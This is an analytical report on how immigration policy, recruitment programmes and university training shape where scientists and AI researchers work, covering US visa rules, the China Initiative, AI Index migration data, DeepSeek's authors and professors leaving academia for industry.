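The best-known defendant in the US Justice Department's China Initiative was Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department. Under his Thousand Talents contract, a university in Wuhan promised him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying about the arrangement and of tax offences. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The Justice Department ended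 the program in February 2022 and acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent.

The initiative may have driven out more scientists than it stopped from working for China. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. In their survey of around 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61 percent had thought about leaving.

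The rise can't all be due to prosecutions. The pandemic began in the same period, Chinese research budgets were growing, and departures had already been increasing for years. But the initiative gave established scientists a reason to leave, and they were the group that China's money had failed to attract. Lieber took a post at Tsinghua University's campus in Shenzhen in 2025.

CNN counted at least 85 scientists, including more than half a dozen AI experts, who left American institutions for full-time jobs in China between the start of 2024 and September 2025. Thousands of Chinese researchers are now leaving the United States, partly because of uncertain funding and suspicion of China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But Hannas, Chang and Chou argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (2024)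 that the return of famous senior scientists is not necessarily a disaster for the United States, or good for China.

China kept recruiting but became more secretive. In 2019 it renamed the Thousand Talents Plan and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants. In 2021 a government fund for young scientists abroad took over much of the role of the plan's youth branch. Reuters reported in 2023 that another programme, Qiming, was recruiting experts in sensitive fields such as chips, with typical signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan. That is six to ten times the old bonus for young scientists. Without public lists, economists can't easily check whether the larger bonuses attract better people.

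### Four years with the atomic bomb

No state in any of these episodes got a monopoly on the scientists it wanted. The United States and Britain each employed 26 of the 93 dismissed chemists. The Soviet Union built long-range missiles without von Braun. The many scientists who returned to China helped raise its presence in elite journals, but 73 percent of the papers in those journals in 2022 still had no author based in China.

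The German rocket engineers on Gorodomlya probably saved the Soviet Union some time in its first years of rocket building. China's recruitment programme gave young scientists their own laboratories sooner than they would have had them abroad, though the gain for Chinese science as a whole is hard to detect.

The clearest head start was in the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. Refugees helped build it. Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to take the idea seriously, and Hans Bethe led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Some of the most important work came from refugees whom the United States had not recruited. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, England, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium, and Britain shared the result with the Americans.

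The Manhattan Project needed more than scientists. It cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people, which no other country could afford during the war. Britain had the physicists Frisch and Peierls but did not test a bomb until 1952.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Germany for Britain and later worked at Los Alamos, helped end it by giving the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians generally think this saved the Soviets a year or two.

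## How immigration policy changes where AI researchers work

Most foreign AI researchers in the United States came for a degree, found a job and stayed. Few came because a government recruited them. The visa system is therefore the country's nearest equivalent to a talent programme, and the Trump administration has tightened it since 2025.

### From student visa to green card

A student in Beijing who has won a place on an American doctoral programme in machine learning needs an F-1 visa. To get one, the student must persuade a consular officer that they intend to go home after their studies, even though the United States might want them to stay.

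A US proclamation from May 2020, which has no end date, also bars Chinese graduate students with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. The US government has not published a full list of these organisations, so applicants from some universities can't know in advance whether the rule bars them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The State Department refused just under 2,000 visas under the rule in the 2021 fiscal year, but that figure doesn't include people who decided not to apply.

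Policy towards other Chinese students has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Trump also tried to bar new foreign students from Harvard. A court blocked the ban and it later expired, but appeal judges were still discussing the case more than ten months afterwards, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*.

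After graduating, a scientist can usually work for up to three years on the student visa. To stay longer, most need an H-1B, an employer-sponsored visa for skilled workers. It lasts three years, with a possible three-year extension, and Congress caps the basic programme at 65,000 visas a year, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) explains. Another 20,000 go to people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, but frontier labs that operate as companies are not.

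When companies want more visas than the cap allows, the government holds a lottery. Everyone used to have the same chance, but a rule that took effect on February 27, 2026, in time for that year's lottery, favours better-paid workers, according to Dickinson Wright's *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* (2026). The rule sorts workers into four pay levels for their occupation and area, and gives someone at the top level four entries and someone at the bottom level one. The table shows the odds the Department of Homeland Security predicted when it proposed the rule. The last column gives the chance of winning at least once in three yearly attempts if the odds stay the same.

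| Pay level | Entries | Chance in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| Second | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| Third | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| Highest | 4 | 61% | 94% |
| Anyone, under the old rule | 1 | 30% | 65% |

The real odds in 2026 were probably better because large IT outsourcing firms reportedly cut their registrations by 92 percent (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026).

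The new rule suits frontier labs because someone paid $1 million a year is certain to be at the highest pay level. A start-up that offers a modest salary and a large block of shares does worse, because the levels depend on salary. The most famous researchers can avoid the lottery with an O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no annual cap, and employers can renew it indefinitely. Applicants prove their ability with evidence such as prizes, influential papers and high pay, which new graduates may lack.

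The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. Citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of these, or 9,800, whatever the country's population. Chinese applicants in the main skilled categories typically wait several years. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, calculated in 2023 that new Indian applicants would face a wait of 134 years. Top researchers can apply in a faster category, but Indian and Chinese applicants often have to queue there too.

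Workers can usually keep extending an H-1B while they wait for a green card, but someone who loses their job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor. Travelling abroad is also risky, because a worker whose visa has expired needs a new one to return. When the State Department began checking H-1B applicants' social media in December 2025, consulates in India postponed many interviews by months.

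Some people also face rules unrelated to their work. According to Whetstone (2026), in *Major Litigation Update*, the government froze immigration applications from nationals of 39 countries until a court struck the freeze down in June 2026. Iran, which has produced many computer scientists, was one of the 39.

These rules probably help established labs keep people. An H-1B worker can move to another large company, which will have immigration lawyers and can file the papers quickly, but leaving to found a start-up is much riskier. A long wait for a green card therefore works a little like a non-compete clause, even in California, where such clauses are generally unenforceable.

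### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. Application fees had generally been under $5,000, according to Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*.

The fee applied mainly to people who were outside the United States when the employer filed, as Littler's *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy* explains. A lab usually owed nothing when it hired a new graduate from Stanford but had to pay if it hired the same person from Toronto or Beijing.

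The $100,000 fee is trivial for a frontier lab. A star researcher on $30 million a year earns that much in a little over a day, and for a more typical lab researcher on $1 million, the fee adds about 3 percent to the cost of three years' pay. For a university postdoc on $50,000, it adds two-thirds. The fee would also use up 5 percent of a start-up's first $2 million. Universities can bring in some postdocs on exchange visas instead, but a start-up has fewer ways around the fee if its recruit does not qualify for an O-1 visa.

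The $100,000 H-1B fee would do little to stop anyone from hiring star researchers, but it would make it harder for universities and small companies to hire people who might become stars. The proclamation also allows exemptions for a person, a company or an industry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS Announce $100,000 H-1B Fee*. A government that wanted to help one lab gather foreign researchers could exempt that lab and charge its rivals.

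Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it, and the law firm Fragomen (2025) told employers that it remained in effect. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for twenty states that had sued. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*, he found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised the president to impose, and that the agencies had broken rulemaking law. The decision covered employers nationwide, including universities.

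Four days later Sorokin paused the ruling, which brought the fee back. On July 24 an appeals court refused to keep the fee in place while the government appealed. The Department of Homeland Security then said it strongly disagreed but would not collect the fee as long as the ruling stood, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026).

Trump nevertheless extended the order in September 2026 until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A separate order calls for closer scrutiny of companies that sponsor foreign workers while laying off Americans, which could affect the large technology companies. A federal judge in California has since thrown out the policies behind the fee as well, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The order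 formally remains in place, but these rulings prevent the government from collecting the fee unless a higher court overturns them.

Uncertainty about the fee would also lead many departments to choose someone already in the country. A university that chose a foreign postdoc in May 2026 would have owed the fee that month, but not on June 8, then owed it again on June 12, but not by the end of July.

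### What earlier restrictions did

The United States restricted immigration far more severely in the 1920s. A 1921 law capped yearly immigration from each country at 3 percent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. In 1924 Congress lowered the cap to 2 percent and based it on the 1890 census, taken before most immigrants from eastern and southern Europe had arrived. Far fewer scientists came from those regions afterwards, although lawmakers had not been thinking about scientists.

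Moser and San (2020), in *Immigration, Science, and Invention*, used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to study the effects of the US immigration quotas of the 1920s. They estimate that by the 1950s American science had lost 1,170 scientists born in eastern and southern Europe because of the quotas. In fields where such immigrants had worked before the quotas, American scientists' patenting fell by 68 percent relative to other fields. American-born scientists also patented less in those fields, so the quotas do not seem to have created opportunities for them.

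The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The missing scientists equalled less than 1.5 percent of those in the data. Even if they would have clustered in a few fields, each one's absence would have had to hold back many colleagues to produce a 68 percent fall. Some of the fields may have been slowing anyway. But the study of refugee chemists supports the direction of the result. It examined a very different change in immigration and found that the chemists' arrival increased American patenting in their fields.

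Modern companies can hire the same person in another country, an option few employers had in 1924. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied multinational companies after the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that depended on the visas expanded their foreign offices more than others did. Glennon also studied years in which the government allocated visas by lottery, so luck largely determined how many workers each company lost. For every visa a company failed to get, it hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Much of this work went to China, India and Canada.

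Frontier labs should find it even easier to employ researchers abroad than the companies in Glennon's study did. A researcher in London or Zurich can run experiments on chips in Texas, and the large labs already have offices in several countries. OpenAI opened its Zurich office with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, though visas may have had nothing to do with that choice.

A visa limit therefore hurts a country more than a company. An American lab that hires a researcher in London instead of the United States keeps most of the benefit. The United States loses the researcher's taxes and teaching, and the chance that the researcher will later start an American company. It can also do less to stop the researcher from joining a foreign lab.

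### Are AI researchers still coming?

Two widely quoted findings seem to conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from the Stanford institute HAI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and fell 80 percent in the latest year.

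Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers came from MacroPolo's sample of authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are doctoral students or postdocs. Ten moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. Losing 13 percent over six years is about 2.3 percent a year, which is very low given the prosecutions, visa delays and pandemic travel bans of that period. Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share who stayed could easily be from 80 to 93 percent.

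This covers only people who had already settled in the United States by 2019, whereas the AI Index seems to measure how many new researchers are arriving.

However, the AI Index's headline probably misdescribes its own data. Its percentages appear to describe net flow, the measure used in the report's mobility section, which is the number of researchers who arrive in the United States minus the number who leave. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, so the country was still gaining researchers. The headline presents the percentages as a fall in the number of people moving to the United States, as does Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own summary.

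The AI Index labels these figures as 12-month averages, not yearly totals. Every country's 2025 figure is a whole number of twelfths, as would result from averaging twelve monthly counts. If they were calculated this way, the United States gained about 3,900 people over a year at the peak and about 312 in 2025. The 2025 gain is tiny compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the AI Index counts in the country.

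Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only moderately. In a hypothetical example, 9,000 people arrive in a year and 5,100 leave, for a gain of 3,900. Three years later, 5,400 arrive and 5,100 leave, for a gain of 300. Arrivals have fallen by 40 percent and the net gain by 92 percent. The 5,100 who leave are about 2.3 percent of 220,520, the same rate at which the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left. So both findings can be true even if nobody has become more likely to leave.

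The two findings also seem to cover mostly different people. The AI Index's data come from the British firm Zeki and cover people in 21 countries outside China. The countries with net gains in 2025 gained about 502 people in total, and those with net losses lost about 498. These totals would be unlikely to match so closely if they included moves to and from other countries, so the AI Index probably leaves out most moves between China and the United States.

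Two delays in the data also suggest that the 2025 figure will rise in later editions. People often update their online profiles late, and Stanford HAI says Zeki uses their last known residence until they do. That hides recent moves in both directions and pushes the net figure towards zero. The data also leave people out until they have contributed to AI research, data collections or models. Someone who moved to Boston for a doctorate in 2025 may not have published anything yet, whereas people who moved in 2017 have had eight years to do so.

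Even so, some of the decline is probably real. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. New foreign enrolments fell by 17 percent in autumn 2025 at the universities it surveyed.

Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that the United States is attracting fewer new researchers from China. In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were studying or working in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2025 imply that only about 21 percent were. The share fell mainly because many more people were doing good research in China. Chinese-educated researchers in the United States made up about 15 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 12 percent in 2025, when the conference was about four times as large. Their number must therefore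 have more than tripled, though some were already in the country in 2019 and had not yet published at NeurIPS.

American immigration policy has therefore not emptied American labs, and most of the people who built them have stayed. The slower danger to a country that wants to corner the field is losing today's doctoral students, who would replace senior researchers as they retire or move on.

### What other countries attracted

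Other governments have advertised for the researchers that America turns away. Most announce how much they will spend, which is a poor guide to how many people move. The AI Index allows a rough comparison because it uses the same method for each country. The right-hand column shows its monthly averages multiplied by 12.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net gain over a year |
|---|---|---|
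| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 |

Even in its worst recent year, the United States gained five times as many people as the United Kingdom. These counts have the same weaknesses as the American ones, and differences of a few dozen people could easily be noise. They are also too early to show the effects of schemes that began in 2025.

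Britain's main route is the Global Talent visa, which lets recognised researchers come without a job offer. It admits a few thousand people a year across science, technology and the arts. In 2025 a five-year visa cost about £6,000 up front, mostly for a health charge, and roughly the same again for each family member. That is far less than the $100,000 H-1B fee, but the applicant often pays it, whereas an American employer would have to pay the H-1B fee. That year the government also created a £54 million fund to attract 60 to 80 researchers, including members of their teams. Not all of them will work on AI, but even if they did, they would increase Britain's total in the table by only about 0.2 percent.

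The European Union announced €500 million in May 2025 to attract scientists from abroad. The early results are mostly applications. Applications from scientists in the United States for one of the EU's most prestigious grants roughly tripled, to a little over 100. Aix-Marseille University in France offered about 20 posts to American scientists and received almost 300 applications, many from climate researchers and social scientists. The EU's ordinary work permit for skilled people, the Blue Card, brings in far more people. Member states issued about 89,000 in 2023, almost four-fifths of them in Germany, but few recipients could lead work on an AI model.

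Canada got the quickest response. In July 2023 it offered open work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, and applicants filled the quota within two days. Not all of them meant to move, since an open permit is also a backup for someone who might lose their American visa. In December 2025 the Canadian government announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers over about 12 years. In the AI Index's data, Canada had a strong inflow around 2020, but by 2025 more people were leaving than arriving.

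The Gulf states gained the most for their size. Each increased its number of AI researchers by about 1 percent in a year, compared with 0.1 percent for the United States. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year residence permits and founded a university devoted to AI in 2019, with Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University as its president. Dubai alone issued 158,000 of these permits in 2023, but they also go to property investors, doctors and good students, so the total is almost useless as a measure of AI migration. At a net gain of 31 people a year, the Emirates would need about 350 years of migration to match the Netherlands' current total of 13,960 AI authors and inventors.

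China introduced the K visa on October 1, 2025, for young foreigners with science or technology degrees. Applicants do not need an employer sponsor, which makes it simpler on paper than the US H-1B. The government does not seem to have published how many people have received one. The visa drew angry comments from Chinese graduates struggling to find jobs. Foreign researchers in China also still face a language barrier and internet censorship. Hong Kong's talent schemes had brought in roughly 200,000 people by 2025, but the great majority came from mainland China.

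China has more to offer Chinese researchers than foreign ones. Chinese companies now train models near the frontier, so a Chinese researcher no longer has to move to America and work in a second language to do the same. Yang Zhilin was one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than $1 billion and makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

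### Researchers or secrets

Americans who worry about competition with China disagree about what to do with people like Yang. In 2021 a government commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended making it much easier for highly skilled foreigners to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang also want more certainty about visas for foreign students, including Chinese ones. But in March 2025 the Republican congressman Riley Moore introduced a bill to end student visas for Chinese citizens, arguing that China uses students to spy and steal technology.

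Supporters of admitting more researchers can point to how many Chinese-educated researchers already work in the United States. In the Carnegie figures for 2025, China has about 1.2 researchers for each one in the United States. If every Chinese-educated researcher in the United States moved to China, the ratio would be about 2.4. Nobody expects that to happen, but it shows how much the United States could lose by turning away Chinese researchers to protect secrets. Each researcher who stays in China because the United States refused a visa leaves the American total one lower, and the Chinese total one higher, than if the visa had been granted.

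Concerns about espionage have some basis in real cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Chinese law also requires citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and officials can pressure relatives in China, so even a loyal researcher may have to choose between their employer and their family.

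One conviction cannot show how common this is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, but its list omits undiscovered cases. About 46 percent of the cases involved hacking, which a visa ban would not prevent, and some of the others involved Americans whom China had recruited.

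Yang's case is harder to answer than Ding's because he does not seem to have stolen anything. He learned a great deal in America and used it to build a competitor. Of the ten researchers who returned, two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Moonshot alone may outweigh the contributions of many of the 87 who stayed. But refusing Yang an American visa would have removed only part of what he later contributed to China, because he had already graduated from Tsinghua and could have taken a doctorate there or in Britain.

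Present evidence favors admitting Chinese students. Most of them stay, and most of their university research is work that they and their professors want to publish. The important secrets are inside AI labs, and most of them probably last only months, while a researcher who stays can be useful for decades. The case for admission is weaker for someone who would have access to a lab's most valuable training methods, because a single large theft could help a rival more than years of that person's ordinary work would help the lab.

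A government can restrict access to particular secrets without refusing visas. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, so a company needs a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on some advanced chip designs. The 2020 proclamation is much cruder, because it can keep out a graduate student who would only have worked on published research but doesn't cover an engineer from the same university who applies for an H-1B visa to work at a frontier lab.

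## How quickly new researchers are trained elsewhere

Even if a buyer hired every top AI researcher and kept all their secrets, universities and labs elsewhere would go on training new ones. Training a frontier AI researcher takes about twelve years from the start of university, but thousands of people are already most of the way through.

### From first lecture to frontier work

A bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate together typically take more than eight years, according to a South Korean university quoted by The Korea Times (2026). New researchers then need practice at a lab with enough compute for large experiments, and few universities have that much.

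| Researcher | First degree | Doctorate | Well-known work | Years from first degree to that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 2005 | 2013 | AlexNet, an early success in image recognition (2012) | 7 |
| Kaiming He | 2007 | 2011 | ResNet (2015) | 8 |
| John Jumper | 2007 | 2017 | AlphaFold2 (2020) | 13 |
| Yang Zhilin | 2015 | 2019 | Kimi (2023) | 8 |

The median is eight years after the first degree, or about twelve after starting university. Three of the four did this work three or four years after their doctorate, and Sutskever did it before finishing his. Four famous people are a poor sample, and some researchers, such as Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018, have no doctorate.

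A much larger dataset covers 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, reports that the median age of those in industry has fallen from 39 to 37. Someone aged 37 probably started university about 19 years ago. That overstates how long it takes to train a researcher, because it includes the years people have worked since becoming good at the job.

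Companies often hire people much earlier. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm in the next one to three years by 2–6 percentage points. Many doctoral students have such a paper before they graduate, so a company that loses senior staff can look for replacements among current students.

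### Does high pay attract students?

Top AI researchers in industry were highly paid long before the offers of 2025. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary puts the earnings of the top 1 percent at $1.94 million, up from $595,000 in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably explains little of this rise, because most people who finished a doctorate in 2024 had started by about 2019. Most people who chose a doctorate because of ChatGPT will finish around 2028 or later, and an 18-year-old inspired by the $100 million job offers of 2025 might do frontier work in about 2037.

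It isn't clear that such offers inspire many 18-year-olds. Computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Students may have worried that AI would take the programming jobs new graduates usually get, and they can't infer much about an ordinary graduate's pay from a huge offer to one famous researcher. Older students, who are closer to research jobs, seem more interested. The number of master's graduates in fields related to AI software rose by 17 percent from 2023 to 2024.

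Decisions that students and governments made years ago therefore largely determine how many new researchers will be available for the rest of this decade.

### More degrees in China, South Korea and Singapore

China made many of those decisions early. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports in *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) that China's output of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has grown by about 9 percent a year since 2000, compared with 3 percent in the United States. Over 22 years at those rates, annual output grows 6.7-fold in China and 1.9-fold in the United States. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) noted that by January 2025 China was also producing more doctorates in AI-related fields than the United States. China's AI research workforce grew by at least 20 percent a year, from under 10,000 people in 2015 to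 the 52,000 that Zhang reported for 2024.

Bachelor's degrees in AI have spread even faster. Only 35 Chinese institutions had approval to offer one in 2018, but more than 600 did by 2026, according to Zou (2026), in *Universities cater to AI study demand*. Top universities are still adding places, concentrated in AI, chips and similar fields, and Southeast University alone planned to admit 600 more students in 2026, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026).

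These numbers overstate the change because universities often set up AI schools by merging existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation. The new degrees are also too recent to be a major cause of China's present strength. Someone who began a four-year AI degree in 2019 graduated in 2023 and would finish a doctorate in about 2028. Today's leading Chinese researchers mostly studied in older departments.

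Some Chinese university leaders doubt that the new courses teach the right things. Fang Fuquan, the president of Capital Normal University, warned against neglecting mathematics and the basic sciences in favour of AI applications. People who learn to apply existing models cannot replace researchers who can invent better ones.

South Korea is trying to shorten researchers' training. In March 2026 it changed its higher education law so that students can earn a doctorate within five and a half years of entering university, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Integrates into Classrooms*. Jeonbuk National University plans a three-year bachelor's degree followed by five terms of combined master's and doctoral study. That saves at least two and a half years, but someone who starts in 2027 won't finish until 2032. Nobody knows yet whether the graduates will be as good as those who train for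 longer.

KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, opened an AI college in 2026 with places for 100 undergraduates, 150 master's students and 50 doctoral students. It planned to start with 20 full-time professors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST to Establish AI College with 300 Students*. Three other science institutes are due to get similar colleges by 2027. The new college does not explain KAIST's rise in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions, where it climbed twelve places to third between 2022 and 2025.

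Singapore's two largest universities rose in the same ranking, the National University of Singapore from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. The government has promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, including money to develop talent at every stage from before university to professorships, according to its digital ministry's announcement *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026). A national programme also funds AI Singapore's *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme*, which supports doctoral students at local universities.

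### Learning at work

Companies can train people too, though the formal schemes are small. The South Korean electronics group LG opened its own AI graduate school in 2022. It had produced 13 master's and two doctoral graduates when it prepared to take 17 more students in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily. The master's programme takes one year and the doctorate at least three. The curriculum includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on, according to The Korea Times. Applicants must bring a real problem from their factory, laboratory or design team, Asia News Network (2025) reported. Training people on these problems is a good way to improve LG's products, but it probably won't produce many people who could lead work on a frontier model.

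Singapore's larger AI apprenticeship programme has trained more than 400 people since 2018 on projects that companies commissioned, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Its graduates are skilled practitioners rather than frontier researchers.

Most of the relevant training is informal. A new graduate joins a lab, works on one part of a model beside people who have done it before, and takes on a larger part of the next one. No government counts how many people learn this way, but the author lists on a lab's papers give some idea.

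### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was competing with American labs by January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five main papers. In June 2026, they published an update covering all seven papers through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. They relied on OpenAlex, a free database of research papers that records the institutions listed by each paper's authors.

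| | Five papers (2025) | Seven papers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Everyone in Johnston and Zegart's sample had helped write a Chinese company's papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave", but the figure can't support that, because Chinese researchers who stayed in America to work for OpenAI or Google were very unlikely to be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in the United States and found that most had stayed.

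The 53.5 percent figure is more useful but also uncertain. OpenAlex had no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. If all 85 had worked only in China, the share would be 65 percent, and if none had, it would be 41 percent. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, since authors missing from such databases tend to be young, with few publications. But the database can also miss a period of study abroad that produced no paper.

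OpenAlex also seems to mix up people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital, a Texas cancer centre and the drug company Pfizer among the American institutions, all unlikely places for language-model researchers to have worked. They also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to public biographies he earned his degrees at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Mistakes like these add foreign experience that people never had, so the true share of researchers with purely Chinese careers may well be higher.

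The figures for the core team point to the same problem. In both studies, 31 people had worked on every paper, and they must be the same 31, since nobody could join the group later. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. Four of them may have gone abroad between the studies, but a change in the database seems more likely.

Even a perfect database could not show who had the important ideas. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors: 148 under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from), 17 under business and compliance, and two in more than one category. The R1 paper names only 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. Authorship also doesn't show who still works at the lab. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in 2025.

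Citation counts are a poor guide to researchers' experience. Zegart and Johnston use them to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports had suggested, but the counts include citations of DeepSeek's own papers. According to the update, the recent jump in citations partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

Despite these faults, the studies show that a lab can build a strong team mostly from people trained in China. An American employer that hired every researcher in San Francisco would take almost no one from that team. DeepSeek's author list also grew by 133 in about a year. Some of the new authors will be support staff or experienced recruits, but others are probably young researchers who learned much of the work at DeepSeek.

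### Hiring the people who teach

A buyer might slow the supply of new researchers by hiring the professors who train them. By 2019, 68 percent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors who had left North American universities. They found 211 who left between 2004 and 2018, including 70 who also kept a university post. Of these professors, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded AI start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the professors, and Carnegie Mellon University lost 16, all of them tenured. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a later count of 42 departures in 2018 and 33 in 2019.

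Gofman and Jin then looked at whether students at the affected universities later founded AI companies. When tenured departures four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer graduates became AI founders, and those who did raised about 20 percent less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect. This suggests that the harm came from never having the chance to learn from a professor, not from losing one partway through their studies. A follow-up described in Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* found that professors who stayed partly at the university did students more harm than those who left completely.

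Professors don't leave at random, so something other than their departures might explain the pattern. A local slump is an unlikely explanation, because 87 percent of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. Trouble at the university would probably also have reduced the number of start-ups in other areas of information technology, but the departures had no effect on that number.

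The effect is small in absolute terms. The average university produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5 percent fall means about one fewer founder every 30 years. More importantly, the study counts start-ups, not researchers. It found no sign that departures stopped universities from attracting talented doctoral students, so departures may have reduced what students learned more than the number of students.

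Companies also hire people who would have become professors. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited academics at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. According to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the study's model implies that highly cited researchers five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. That compares two extremes, and moving could still be uncommon even among the highly cited researchers. For example, if one in 2,000 of the veterans moved each year, one in 20 of the highly cited researchers would.

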